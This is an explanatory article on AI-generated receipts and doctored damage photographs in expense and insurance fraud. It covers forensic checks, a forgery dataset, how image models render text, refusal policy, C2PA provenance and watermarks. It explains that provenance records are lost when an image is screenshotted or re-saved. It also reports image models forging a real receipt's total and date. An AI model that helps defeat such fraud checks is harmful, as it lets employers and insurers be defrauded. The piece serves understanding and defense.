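# AI-generated receipts and doctored damage photographs in expense and insurance claims, 2024–2026

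## How receipts and photographs served as proof, and how they were faked before 2025

Expense and insurance claims fraud often depends on a false document. An employee claims for a dinner that never took place, or a motorist claims for a dent that does not exist, and each sends a picture as evidence. From March 2025 anyone could make such a picture in seconds with an image model, a generative AI system that produces or edits pictures from written instructions. Expense platforms and insurers have since published many counts of AI fakes. Most come from companies that sell detection, and they are hard to interpret without knowing the earlier level of forgery, which was already substantial. People were faking receipts decades before AI could, and by early 2024 British motor insurers were complaining about doctored photographs of cars.

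### The two workflows

An expense claim usually starts when an employee pays out of their own pocket, photographs the receipt, uploads the picture to an expense platform and types in the amount. Software extracts the merchant, date and total from the picture. *Report Approvals*, a help page from the expense platform Expensify, says the software compares the total on the receipt with the amount the employee entered and sends any mismatch to a person. The software also applies the employer's policy. The settings in Expensify's *Deep Dive* include a maximum age for an expense, a maximum amount, and the amount above which the employee must attach a receipt.

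An expense report that breaks no rule may go to one approver, a chain of approvers, or no approver. In one of Expensify's examples, an employee submits a $1,200 flight and $950 of accommodation, and the report goes to a second person because the $2,150 total exceeds the manager's $2,000 approval limit. Employers can let the software approve small amounts automatically. The software can also select a share of otherwise compliant reports at random for a person to review, 5% by default. At that rate, an employee who files one clean-looking report a month has about a 54% chance of going a year without a random review (0.95 to the power of 12).

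Employers accept such limited checking because examining every receipt is expensive. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, describes an employer with more than 5,000 US staff, each of whom may claim $50 a month for health and fitness. If everyone claimed, someone would have to read more than 5,000 receipts a month, so Workday's instructions show how to approve these claims automatically.

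The employee supplies both the receipt and the typed amount, so comparing them catches little beyond typing errors and careless lies. A company card solves much of this problem because the bank supplies its own record of each payment, which the employer can match against the receipt. When the employee pays in cash or with a personal card, the picture of the receipt is often the only evidence the employer sees.

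Insurance claims involve fewer rules and larger sums than expense claims. After an accident, the policyholder uploads photographs of the damage and a repair invoice or estimate. A claims handler prices the damage, or at some insurers software estimates the repair cost from the pictures, and the insurer pays. An insurer can send an engineer or adjuster to inspect the car or house, but each visit costs money and delays the payment, which customers dislike. Without a visit, the insurer has to trust that the photograph matches the object. Verisk, a data company that sells image-fraud detection to insurers, points out that a photograph of somebody else's damage can easily go unnoticed when no adjuster inspects the property or vehicle.

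Employers and insurers moved to images mostly because they were cheaper and faster, but also because they believed forgery was difficult. Business Age writes that the standard expense workflow rested on the assumption that faking a convincing receipt took real effort, specialist knowledge or equipment that most employees lacked. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, likewise writes that fraud used to require some technological skill. This is roughly right for photographs of damage, but it had stopped being true for receipts long before 2025.

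### Template receipts and altered receipts

A template receipt is a fake made by filling in a ready-made form, usually on a website. Paper versions are older than the web. A commenter on the security blog post *Fake Amazon Receipt Generators* (Schneier, 2010) recalled a late-1970s advertisement for a book of blank restaurant receipts, sold for use "in case you lose a receipt". Another said they had employed someone who kept a stack of blank credit card slips for his expense reports.

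That post responded to a free program that produced receipts for Amazon purchases nobody had made. GFI Software warned in *Web program creates fake receipts* (2010) that scammers were emailing these receipts to sellers and asking for refunds or replacements. Schneier added that the receipts would work just as well on an employer. One reader objected that anyone with a genuine receipt could already make a better fake by hand. Another replied that readers of a security blog could do so but ordinary small-time crooks could not, and that the program mattered because it let people without the skill make fakes. Fifteen years later, people had the same argument about image models, almost word for word.

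Fake receipts were cheap and openly available. Adweek's *This Exists* described a shop that printed 15 made-to-order receipts for $15, labelling them as novelties while reminding visitors that bosses rarely challenge expense reports. According to Resourceful Finance Pro's *Tool makes T&E fraud a breeze*, a New York steakhouse's website split the price of a meal into several receipts from invented businesses, so that a large steak could pass as sandwiches and office supplies. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, took action against sellers of fake pay stubs, utility statements and insurance cards. One seller had printed "For Entertainment Purpose Only" on some of the documents, but buyers could easily remove it.

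Other employees altered real receipts. The Points Guy, a travel site, quoted a traveller who used a word processor to raise a hotel bill from $226 to $426. An auditor described in the Journal of Accountancy how staff in one design department had submitted the same receipt several times, with a different tip and total on each copy. The sums were often small compared with what the employee stood to lose. InvestmentNews reported in *Finra bars another wirehouse broker involved in expense report snafu* that Finra, the US brokerage industry's regulator, had barred a broker for falsifying receipts to claim $4,910 for childcare.

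The best-known case involved Wells Fargo, which paid for dinner when its investment bankers stayed late for client work. ThinkAdvisor (2018) reported allegations that bankers had altered the time on emailed receipts so that earlier meals would qualify. Washington Examiner, in *Wells Fargo fires investment bankers over meal-reimbursement violations*, put the number suspended or fired at more than a dozen. The bank said that concerned colleagues had raised the matter with their managers, so the discovery came from employees' reports rather than from anyone examining the receipts, which online delivery companies had issued.

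The closest thing to a baseline for how common these fakes were is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. It covers 2,402 cases of fraud by employees, managers and owners that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Expense reimbursement schemes appeared in 306 of them, or 13%. These schemes had a median loss of $36,000 and ran for a median of 18 months before detection, compared with 12 months for all cases. Because they were all detected by September 2025, at least half must have begun by March 2024, a year before image models could generate a convincing receipt.

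Investigators caught these cases and chose to submit them, so the 13% doesn't show how many expense claims are false. It also includes schemes that need no forgery. ACFE divides expense schemes into mischaracterised expenses, overstated expenses, fictitious expenses and multiple reimbursements. An employee who passes off a family dinner as a client dinner can use a genuine receipt, and one who claims the same expense twice needs only a second copy of the receipt. Easier forgery mainly helps with overstated and fictitious expenses, but ACFE doesn't give separate figures for the four types.

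Across all types of fraud in its sample, ACFE found that fraudsters still faked physical documents more often than electronic ones. They created false physical documents in 39% of cases and altered physical documents in 33%, compared with 28% each for creating and altering electronic files. Many cases fell into more than one category.

### Doctored photographs in motor claims

*A new wave of vehicle insurance fraud fueled by generative AI* lists the traditional forms of motor fraud as staged accidents, exaggerated damage and forged documents. Reusing an old picture became a cheaper method once claims could be made with photographs, and it requires no editing. Verisk describes claimants passing off photographs from an earlier loss, or from the internet, as evidence of new damage. Appraisers can also reuse photographs. Verisk helped one insurer investigate an appraiser who had submitted 170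 duplicate photographs over two years, on claims for which the insurer had paid out more than $1 million.

A shallowfake is a real photograph or document altered with ordinary editing software. The standard British example comes from LV=, a brand of the insurer Allianz. Fraudsters took a picture of a tradesman's van from his business's social media page, edited a crack into the front bumper and pursued a claim in his name for an accident that never happened, with a false repair invoice for more than £1,000. According to an Allianz press release from spring 2024, LV='s fraud team doubted the claim and found the original picture on social media. Auto Express wrongly presented the van's owner as the fraudster in *AI drives major rise in car insurance fraud as criminals fake evidence*.

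Scott Clayton, Zurich's head of fraud, described a more lucrative version in the company's *Insurance must prepare for a rise in deepfake AI fraud*. Fraudsters took photographs of written-off cars from salvage dealers' websites, edited in a different registration number, and claimed for the total loss of the car with that number, often a high-value one. Clayton said a claims handler would take the photograph at face value because it showed a wrecked car with the right plate. Zurich was also receiving entirely invented repair invoices, estimates and engineers' reports. Criminals no longer needed two vehicles to collide before making a claim, because they could fabricate the whole claim.

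Clayton attributed the invented paperwork to "deepfake" technology, meaning AI. Zurich offered no evidence for this, and invoices can be invented without AI. He acknowledged that the company lacked hard evidence and could not tell whether one gang or many were responsible. He did not say how many cases there were.

Allianz reported a 300% rise in cases in which people had used apps to distort real images, videos and documents, and the figure was widely repeated. The release dates the rise only as "from 2022 and into 2023", and its footnote refers to data on contrived motor accidents from 2021–2022. PetaPixel, in *Fraudsters Are Editing Photos of Damaged Vehicles to Claim Insurance* (2024), drew on reporting in *The Guardian* and gave the comparison as 2021–22 against 2022–23, which fits both sets of dates and is the best reading available.

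Allianz's figure of a 300% rise, which included LV=, covered edited media of every kind and meant that cases had quadrupled. Auto Express wrote that they had "trebled", and *‘Shallowfake’ images fuel motor fraud*, in the Australian trade press, also said they had tripled, which would be a rise of 200%. Auto Express also applied the figure to the whole industry and blamed AI for the rise, while PetaPixel attributed the figure to Zurich as well as Allianz. Most of the period it covered came before ordinary editing software offered inpainting, in which an image model replaces one region of a real picture and leaves the rest unchanged. Verisk dates that step to September 2023, when Adobe added such a function to Photoshop, and says that scammers soon took it up, but gives no count.

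Allianz published no starting number for its 300% increase, so cases could have risen from ten to forty or from a thousand to four thousand. It counted only what its staff had detected, so closer scrutiny would raise the total even if fraud had not increased. It also released the figure while announcing a partnership with a company that sells voice analysis to catch fraudsters. *Allianz turns to AI to tackle huge spike in insurance fraud* (Garlick, 2025) reports that the Association of British Insurers' total for 2023 was 84,400 detected fraudulent claims, worth £1.1 billion. That is about £13,000 a claim. Nobody has published the share that involved an edited picture. The 300% increase is decent evidence that one large insurer was finding more shallowfakes before image models became good at making them, but it can't support much beyond that.

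### What the forensic checks looked for

The simplest way for insurers and expense auditors to test a picture was to read its metadata, the information stored in an image file besides the picture, such as the device, the time and sometimes the place. Verisk recommends comparing the recorded date and location with the claim, and looking for signs that someone has modified the file. Missing metadata is weak evidence of fraud, because messaging services routinely remove it. For digital documents, software can also compare the text of many files and find serial numbers, card numbers or time stamps that recur where they should be unique, which is a good way to detect documents made from the same template.

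Compression leaves a less visible trace. The JPEG format divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into 64 numbers that describe how brightness varies across it, and rounds those numbers in fixed steps. Every save rounds them again. If someone opens a JPEG, draws a new digit over the total and saves the file, the rest of the picture has been compressed twice and the new digit only once. Forensic software looks for regions whose compression history differs from that of their surroundings.

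A forger who copies part of a picture and pastes it elsewhere in the same picture leaves two regions that match too closely, and software can search for such pairs. This works better on photographs of car damage, where two identical scratches are suspicious, than on receipts, where a printer normally produces identical digits.

Camera noise can also help reveal an edited photograph. The pixels of a camera sensor differ slightly in sensitivity, so each camera leaves a faint fixed pattern across every picture it takes, and a patch from another source breaks that pattern. An examiner can tie a photograph to a particular phone only by comparing it with other pictures from that phone, which a claims department rarely has.

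Reverse image search looks for earlier copies of a picture on the web or in an insurer's own archive. It suited the frauds that British insurers were describing, since the pictures of the van and the written-off cars all came from public web pages. It finds nothing when the original was never online. Much of the checking involved no image analysis. Zurich, for example, told its handlers to contact the businesses named on invoices and ask whether the documents were theirs. Kennedys' *Deepfakes in the insurance market*, from a law firm that works for insurers, still called the human eye "often one of the best mechanisms" for spotting manipulated media.

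Compression, copying and noise checks are all designed to find a local change in a genuine picture. A receipt made from a template or generated entirely by an image model has no original picture underneath, so there is no mismatch between an edit and its surroundings to detect. Researchers began to measure this weakness once AI-generated receipts existed.

### A test on 988 receipts

These methods had modest results even on altered genuine receipts, where they should do best. *Receipt Dataset for Document Forgery Detection* (Martínez Tornés, Taburet and colleagues, 2023) introduced a collection called "Find it again", built because real forgeries are hard to obtain, as fraudsters don't share them and companies can't. One of the researchers worked at Yooz, which sells invoice-processing software. The team took scanned receipts from an existing public set and asked 19 volunteers, mostly with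 a computer science background, to falsify some of them with any basic image editors they liked. The scenarios included padding a travel claim and changing a date to revive a warranty. Of the 988 receipts in the collection, 163 (about 16%) were forged.

The volunteers altered 455 areas. About half (234) concerned the total or the payment, and 82 concerned the date or time. The most common technique, used in 353 areas, was copying from elsewhere on the same receipt. This helps a forger because a copied digit already has the right font, ink and paper.

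About half of the receipts in the collection carried legitimate handwriting, highlighting or stamps, such as a note that the meal was a staff outing, and 54 had names or numbers added digitally for filing. A detector that flags any addition would therefore flag many honest people's receipts. The images also came from several scanners and were compressed to varying degrees. In an earlier collection, every receipt was photographed with one fixed camera under a floodlight, and Martínez Tornés and colleagues note that image-based methods could then easily separate forged receipts from genuine ones. That success was due more to the uniform pictures than to the quality of the methods.

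Judging a detector requires both its recall, which is the share of fakes it catches, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of genuine items it wrongly marks as fake. The test set in "Find it again" had 218 receipts, 35 of them forged. A simple classifier that counted the words on each receipt caught four of the forgeries, a recall of 11%. "Find it again" reports that 40% of the receipts the classifier flagged were forged, which means it also flagged six of the 183 genuine receipts, a false-positive rate of about 3%.

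The compression method did much better, with about 79% of its forgery flags correct. But Martínez Tornés and colleagues tested it only on small square crops, not whole receipts, and half of the crops contained a forged area. They suggest it did not do better because receipts are mostly blank paper, which gives the software few statistics to work with, because the forged areas are tiny, and because a digit copied from the same receipt resembles the characters around it.

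The test used equal numbers of forged and genuine crops, but forgeries make up a much smaller share of real claims, so most of the receipts a detector flags can be genuine. Suppose that 20 receipts in 1,000 are fake, and that a detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It catches 16 of the fakes and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 genuine receipts, so about three quarters of the flagged receipts are genuine. The crop test implies a false-positive rate nearer 21%. If that rate also applied to whole receipts, a reviewer would have to check more than 200 genuine receipts to find the same 16 fakes.

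## March 2025: an image model that could write a receipt

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image model that could put legible text into a picture. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI promoted it for logos, diagrams and other "workhorse imagery", and said it could also transform uploaded pictures. The post didn't mention receipts, but people were using the model to generate images of them within four days.

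OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. Some articles date this change to May 2024, when OpenAI announced GPT-4o, the language model that the generator is part of, and included sample pictures. The software developer Willison pointed out in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* that OpenAI took more than ten months to release the feature, and that Google's Gemini offered it first. A count of fake receipts from 2024 therefore can't include any made with GPT-4o's image generator.

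### The first public fakes

On 29 March Deedy Das, a venture capitalist, posted on X a picture of a crumpled $277.02 bill from Epic Steakhouse, a real restaurant in San Francisco. He wrote that too many verification checks relied on real images as proof and that this era was over. The Daily Dot's *‘The era of fraud is here’* (2025) reported that the post had more than 2.3 million views. In *You can now make realistic fake receipts with GPT-4o*, the accounting blogger Oliver described a bill with two filet mignons, a ribeye and a Caesar salad, and judged its subtotal, tax, tip and total accurate.

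Other X users found faults in the image. One said that nothing at Epic costs less than $10, which an expense approver in another city probably wouldn't know. Another noticed that the letters were too perfect and seemed to hover above the creased paper.

For TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s new image generator is really good at faking receipts*, a reporter then generated a fake receipt from an Applebee's in San Francisco. The total had a comma instead of a decimal point, and the amounts didn't add up. When TechCrunch asked why ChatGPT allowed this, OpenAI cited its users' creative freedom.

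Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* tested the tool by asking for a receipt for two coffees from the Philz Coffee chain. The first version lacked the company's logo and unusual drink names, and the address was invented. Further requests made the receipt "a bit more believable". ChatGPT also produced a job offer from Apple, but it would not copy a New Jersey driving licence.

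The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* showed a bar receipt with realistic shadows and creases, and a sick note for the publication's editorial bot. The Decoder worried more about the number of fakes than the quality of any one. If checkers catch 80% of fakes, they miss 20 when people submit 100, and 200 when people submit 1,000. The argument applies best where checks are cursory, as with small expense claims.

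In *Can fake receipts be generated on ChatGPT and used for fraud?* (2025), the Singapore firm Black Dot Research said the picture circulating on X was not "especially convincing" because the text didn't follow the wrinkles in the paper. It was more impressed by a LinkedIn post from a French user, who had reportedly asked ChatGPT to edit the text on a photograph of a real restaurant receipt. When the firm generated its own receipt from scratch, the phone number and logo were wrong.

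Black Dot Research based its finding that an edited receipt looks better than an invented one on other people's pictures, and didn't edit a real receipt itself. The finding is still plausible, and it changes how to read the press coverage. TechCrunch described a French picture from LinkedIn as the most realistic AI-generated receipt it had found. If that was the edited receipt in Black Dot's comparison, which seems likely, much of its realism came from a real receipt.

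All of these were demonstrations, and people tend to post the attempts that work. One X user announced on 2 April that "every detection tool has failed", but the only evidence The Daily Dot found for the claim was a screenshot from one tool. At that point, neither Black Dot Research nor the researchers and security companies Axios spoke to knew of a confirmed fraud using the new model.

### Why earlier models garbled text

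Until then, illegible writing had been one of the easiest ways to recognise an AI image, according to Neowin's *OpenAI defends usage of improved image generator to create fake receipts*. Most earlier image generators, including OpenAI's DALL·E, were diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little of it from the whole picture at each step until the image fits the description.

Such a model learns from pictures paired with captions, and a caption like "a receipt on a table" doesn't list the words on the receipt. The model therefore learns that print generally looks like rows of small dark marks of similar height, but gets little practice connecting particular words with their letters. In many of these systems, the component that encoded the user's request also captured its meaning much better than its spelling. Small errors also matter more in text, because a gap on the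 left of an 8 turns it into a 3, whereas a tree with a misplaced branch still looks like a tree.

GPT-4o's image generator works differently. OpenAI (2025) describes it as an autoregressive model built into ChatGPT. An autoregressive model produces a sequence one piece at a time and picks each piece according to how likely it is, given all the pieces before it. Language models write text this way. For a sequence of n pieces, the probability of the whole is a product:

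p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

For a picture, each piece stands for a small part of the image. If a user asks for a line that reads "Tomato soup 8.00", those characters are already in the sequence before the drawing starts. Once the model has drawn "Tomato sou", it bases the next piece on the request and the letters already drawn, and both make a "p" far more likely than anything else. The model has also learned from a great deal of ordinary text, so it spells better than a model trained only to match pictures with captions.

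OpenAI has only hinted at the details. One of its sample images shows a whiteboard with a proposal to model text, pixels and sound with "one big autoregressive transformer" (transformers are the type of network behind language models). The whiteboard lists "next-level text rendering" as an advantage. According to The Verge, the model builds a picture from left to right and top to bottom, but Gabriel Goh, who led the work, only speculated that this explained the better text. The drawing order is probably only part of the explanation, since Goh also credited many months of small improvements. He said the model still tended to make mistakes on very small text.

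### Why the sums could still be wrong

A till calculates a total and then prints it. An image model draws the digits of a total like letters, as shapes likely to appear in that place. From the receipts in its training data, it can learn that the total sits near the bottom, has two decimal places and is larger than any single item, but no step adds up the items. Copying "Tomato soup" from a request is also easier than drawing a correct total that the request doesn't contain.

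The comma on the Applebee's receipt may have the same cause. French and German receipts use a comma before the cents, so a comma is a likely character in that position, although a San Francisco receipt would normally have a period.

Suppose a meal has three items priced at 12.50, 8.00 and 4.75, for a subtotal of 25.25. Sales tax at 8.25% is 25.25 × 0.0825 = 2.083, so the till prints tax of 2.08 and a total of 27.33. A fake receipt might show tax of 2.80. In an image, that looks as realistic as 2.08, since it has the same digits in a different order, but it implies a tax rate of 11.1% (2.80 ÷ 25.25).

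Rounding can't explain the difference. Any tax between 2.075 and 2.085 rounds to 2.08, so the rate implied by the genuine receipt must be between about 8.22% and 8.26%. Untaxed items can't explain it either, because they would lower the implied rate. If the fake still shows 27.33 at the bottom, anyone who adds up the lines will find the total 72 cents too low. If it shows 28.05, the lines add up correctly, and only someone who checks the tax rate will notice the error.

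A reporter ran into these errors in a published attempt, but they didn't always occur. Oliver wrote that the maths worked "most of the time", without giving a count. Das had asked for a bill that added up, and an image model joined to a language model may draw the right total, because language models can often do short sums correctly. One good steakhouse bill and one bad Applebee's receipt are too few to establish an error rate. Researchers later assembled a larger set of generated receipts, GPT4o-Receipt, to test whether people and language models could spot the fakes.

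### Three kinds of fake

AI fakes include wholly generated documents, real documents with one altered field, and real photographs with added damage. Each kind has different flaws, and the new model was more useful for making some than others. Coverage in spring 2025 mostly didn't distinguish between them.

A fully generated document has no original to copy from, so each detail either comes from the prompt or is filled in by the model. This caused most of the errors in the early demonstrations: the invented Philz address, the wrong phone number for Black Dot Research and the implausibly low steakhouse prices. Someone can check each of these details against the real business, even if the image looks perfect.

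When a forger alters one field on a real receipt, nearly everything on it is still true. The restaurant exists, the phone number works and the paper is real. But the altered field may not fit with the rest. If somebody changes the 27.33 in the example above to 87.33, the total no longer matches the items, whereas changing only the date leaves all the sums correct. The volunteers who forged receipts for "Find it again" altered totals and payments far more often than dates.

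GPT-4o's edits, unlike inpainting, could change parts of an image that the user hadn't mentioned. When Willison uploaded a selfie and asked the model to add a bear, it also mangled the lettering on his T-shirt. On a receipt, the same fault could alter a price or tax number that the user didn't mean to change.

Better text rendering made little difference to doctored damage photographs, because the car, its number plate and the street are real and the model only has to add a dent or a crack. The mistakes to look for are physical, such as a reflection that runs straight across bent metal or a shadow on the wrong side. Photoshop already offered inpainting, so the March 2025 release mainly made such edits more accessible, as ChatGPT's default image tool would now edit an uploaded picture in response to a typed sentence. Better text rendering did help with the repair invoice that often accompanies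 the photograph.

### The image models of 2026

OpenAI has replaced the March 2025 model several times. OpenAI's *New ChatGPT Images is here* (December 2025) claimed another improvement in "denser and smaller text", which makes up most of a receipt. ChatGPT Images 2.0, which developers use under the name GPT-Image-2, followed in April 2026. The safety document published with it, *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), again lists dense text among the improvements.

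For arithmetic, the more important addition in Images 2.0 was a "thinking mode", in which the system reasons and uses tools before it makes the picture. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* describes the system planning the composition before generating a pixel. In principle this removes the main cause of wrong sums, because a language model can work out 25.25, 2.08 and 27.33 as text, and the image generator then only has to copy them. The system can also double-check its output, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT's new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*.

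eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* reported that when Images 2.0 launched, only paying subscribers got the thinking mode, while free users got a faster version without it. OpenAI declined to tell TechCrunch what kind of model Images 2.0 was, so the account of how GPT-4o drew text may not apply to its successors.

Images 2.5 replaced it on 8 September 2026. OpenAI's main claim in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) is that the model is better at "editing only what you've asked for". Unrequested changes had spoiled Willison's T-shirt. Of the three kinds of fake, the improvement should matter most for the altered field and the added damage. OpenAI released the model to ChatGPT users on every tier and said people were creating more than 3 billion images a week with its image tools.

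Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) offers some independent support for the claim. It praised the tool's precise edits and found AI images "definitely getting harder to tell", though the tests involved a cat, a tattoo and a logo. Axios has a commercial agreement with OpenAI, which it disclosed in its 2025 article on scammers.

Google has been more open about its models' weaknesses. In late 2026 it offers Nano Banana Pro and the cheaper Nano Banana 2.1. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card*, which covers Nano Banana Pro, rates the model "poor in small text", which often blurs at the 1K size (about 1,000 pixels across), and also lists long paragraphs and full pages as weaknesses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* repeats the warning about small text for Nano Banana 2, the February 2026 model that Nano Banana 2.1 replaced in October.

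Photographed receipts are hard for such a model because the text is small. If a 40-line receipt fills 80% of the height of a 1,000-pixel-high picture, each line gets 20 pixels, including the gap between lines. Finance.ua's *Google выпустила новую модель генерации изображений Nano Banana 2.1* reports that, according to Google's model card, Nano Banana 2.1 renders text more accurately than its predecessor but still sometimes blurs small text at 1K. The price of a 1K image fell from 6.7 cents to 3.4 cents. The novelty shop that Adweek described charged a dollar per receipt.

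Google also began moving Google Pics, its image editing app, to Nano Banana 2.1 on 16 November. Google says the upgrade produces cleaner lettering and makes fewer edits that the user didn't request, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*.

The documentation covers arithmetic in much less detail than text. Google DeepMind tells users to check images for accuracy, including any text, and warns that spelling can still go wrong. OpenAI came closer to testing calculation when it assessed Images 2.5 for dangerous capabilities. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes how testers had the model draw a picture containing its working and a final answer, then graded the answer. But the questions concerned biology and cybersecurity, and the card gives no score for arithmetic. A receipt with incorrect sums is still suspect, but without a published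 error rate, investigators can't judge how much reassurance correct sums should give.

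## What the makers of image models allowed, and how they marked the images

After fake receipts made with ChatGPT began to circulate on X in March 2025, OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson told TechCrunch that the company wanted to give users "as much creative freedom as possible", and that fake receipts had honest uses such as "teaching people about financial literacy". She said that every image carried metadata showing that ChatGPT had made it, and that OpenAI acted against users who broke its usage policies, which ban fraud.

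TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts* carried a separate statement in which OpenAI said it monitored image generations "on and off our platform" and used internal tools to verify that its products had made them. The article expressed doubt that the metadata would do anything to stop fraud, because people can easily export an image without it.

OpenAI allowed users to generate images of receipts but banned using them for fraud, and it relied on monitoring and labels to deal with people who ignored the ban. Whether that was reasonable depends on how many people ask for receipts to cheat with, and on whether the label is still there when an employer or insurer opens the file.

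### The argument over refusal

The best argument for allowing fake receipts is that a request rarely reveals its purpose. A props department, a trainer writing an exercise for new auditors and a designer mocking up a till printout may all type the same prompt as a fraudster. Researchers also need fakes, as they did for "Find it again". Refusing requests wouldn't make fake receipts scarce either, since free programs had been producing them since at least 2010.

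OpenAI's own example, teaching financial literacy, is one of the weaker ones. A lesson on budgeting or sales tax needs legible numbers, which any spreadsheet can supply, but it doesn't need creases or coffee stains. Props are a better example because they have to look real.

The best argument for refusing such requests is that the loss falls on somebody who never sees the conversation. The employer or insurer gets only the finished picture, while the image model's maker sees the request before anyone has lost money. If OpenAI closes the account months later, an employer that paid $80 on a fake receipt doesn't get the money back. Refusal also inconveniences most honest users very little, because they can mock up a receipt in a word processor.

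A rough calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that a share p of the people who ask for a certain kind of picture are cheats, that each fake costs a third party an amount L, and that refusal prevents a fraction r of those losses, because the other cheats simply get their fakes elsewhere. Each refusal also costs an honest user an amount C in time and annoyance. Refusing then does more good than harm if

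p × r × L > (1 − p) × C

If a fake costs $50, refusal prevents a fifth of the losses, and an honest user who is refused loses $1 worth of time, refusal is worthwhile once more than about 9% of requests come from cheats. If refusal prevents four fifths of the losses, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. These figures are invented, and only OpenAI has the data to estimate what share of ChatGPT requests come from cheats. That share and the share of losses that refusal prevents both vary a great deal with what the user asks for, so a single rule for all receipts is probably a mistake.

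### A generic receipt, a named restaurant and a changed total

A receipt from an invented café with no particular date is easy to allow because it has the widest range of honest uses and is the least useful to a cheat, since anyone who looks up the café will find that it doesn't exist. It could still get through where nobody checks, as with many small claims, but a receipt made from a template could too.

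A request for a receipt from a named restaurant, with a specified date and total, is harder to decide because an expense claim needs those details. But the best-known requests of this type came from people demonstrating the problem, including reporters at TechCrunch and Axios, and a refusal would have stopped them too. Most honest users could manage with an invented name, so the case for refusing is stronger here than for the generic receipt, although it is weakened by template websites that let people fill in the same details.

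The case for refusing is strongest when somebody uploads a real receipt and asks for a different total. Neowin described a LinkedIn user who gave ChatGPT his receipt from the restaurant Hippopotamus and had it change the price and move the date from 2 December 2024 to 27 March 2025. He was demonstrating the tool too, but there are few honest reasons for such a request. A trainer may want a doctored example, but a customer whose bill is wrong should ask the restaurant for a new one.

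The purpose of this request is also much clearer to the model's maker, because the system has both the genuine document and an instruction to make it false. A rule against it would have to let people straighten a crooked photograph or hide a card number. It would sometimes hinder a trainer, and it wouldn't stop anyone who can use ordinary editing software. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for a rule aimed at fakes that leave almost every other detail on the receipt true.

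Requests to add a dent to an uploaded photograph of a car are harder to judge. Game designers and body shops have plausible reasons to make them, but the potential loss is larger.

In spring 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to imitate some documents, but not receipts. It turned down Axios's request for a driving licence but made a receipt, as well as social media advertisements for Bitcoin investments. A few attempts by reporters can't establish how often a model refuses, or how Images 2.5 handles the same requests.

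### What the policies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid using its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". They don't mention receipts, invoices or photographs of damage. Since the first fake receipts appeared, OpenAI has revised the policies twice, in October 2025 and October 2026, and its summaries of the changes don't mention forged documents either. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (December 2024) also bans fraud, scams and other deceptive actions, but allows for exceptions on educational or artistic grounds.

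Both companies therefore restrict how a picture is used rather than what type of picture it is. Under their rules, a user can generate a fake steakhouse bill as a joke but can't submit it to an employer. The image can be identical in both cases, and the company that makes the model normally sees only the image being generated, not what the user does with it afterwards.

Monitoring works better when the cheating itself happens in the chat. OpenAI has described a scam network whose users ran fake dating profiles, invented investment experts, posed as law enforcement, and generated images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. That pattern is conspicuous, but an employee who asks for one lunch receipt a month leaves OpenAI very little to notice. The passports also show that ChatGPT didn't reliably block forged identity documents, even though it refused to copy a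 driving licence for Axios.

OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing" of its services. Its policies don't define the phrase, but an outside researcher who sent ChatGPT several hundred requests for forged receipts to count the refusals might reasonably worry about losing their account.

### How a signed provenance record works

If the maker allows an image, identifying it as AI-generated depends largely on the label. In 2025, OpenAI labeled its images with a provenance record in the C2PA standard, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company began using these records in 2024, when it added them to images from DALL·E 3.

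The record is a block of data stored in the image file. To make one, the software first calculates a hash of the image, a number of fixed length that depends on every byte of the file except the space set aside for the record. With the widely used SHA-256 method the hash is 256 bits long, and changing a single byte produces a completely different one. The software puts the hash into the record along with details such as the tool and the time. It then signs the record with a private key that only the maker holds:

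record = (tool, time, actions, hash of the image)

signature = Sign(private key, record)

The file also contains a certificate with the matching public key and the maker's name. A checking program recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It uses the public key to test the signature and checks whether the certificate's issuer is on its list of trusted issuers.

If someone changes the total on a ChatGPT-generated receipt from 27.33 to 87.33 in a program that leaves the old record in place, the file's hash changes and the check fails. If the forger instead rewrites the record to list a phone as the source of the picture, the signature no longer matches, and the forger can't make a new OpenAI signature without OpenAI's private key.

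The signature protects well against a false record, but nothing in this scheme prevents the record from being lost. A screenshot creates a new file without the record. Re-saving, converting or uploading a picture can also remove it, often without the user intending it. The result is an image with no record, which is also what most honest people submit.

A C2PA record doesn't always mean that AI was used. According to OpenAI, camera manufacturers and news organisations also use the standard to certify the history of their own pictures. An expense auditor who finds a record therefore has to check who signed it and what it describes.

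### Watermarks in the pixels

On 19 May 2026 OpenAI added a second mark to its images, SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) compares C2PA metadata to a digital birth certificate attached to the file. SynthID instead changes the pixels themselves, too slightly for people to see, and a detector looks for the pattern.

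A simple textbook watermark shows how a pattern can be invisible and still detectable. The maker secretly assigns +1 or −1 to each of n pixels and raises or lowers the brightness of each pixel by a small amount ε accordingly. The detector, which knows the secret pattern, multiplies each pixel's brightness (measured from the average) by its assigned number and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture the positive and negative terms mostly cancel out. In a marked one, every pixel adds another ε to the sum. If brightness varies by a standard deviation of σ, the sum stands out from chance by about

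z = ε√n / σ

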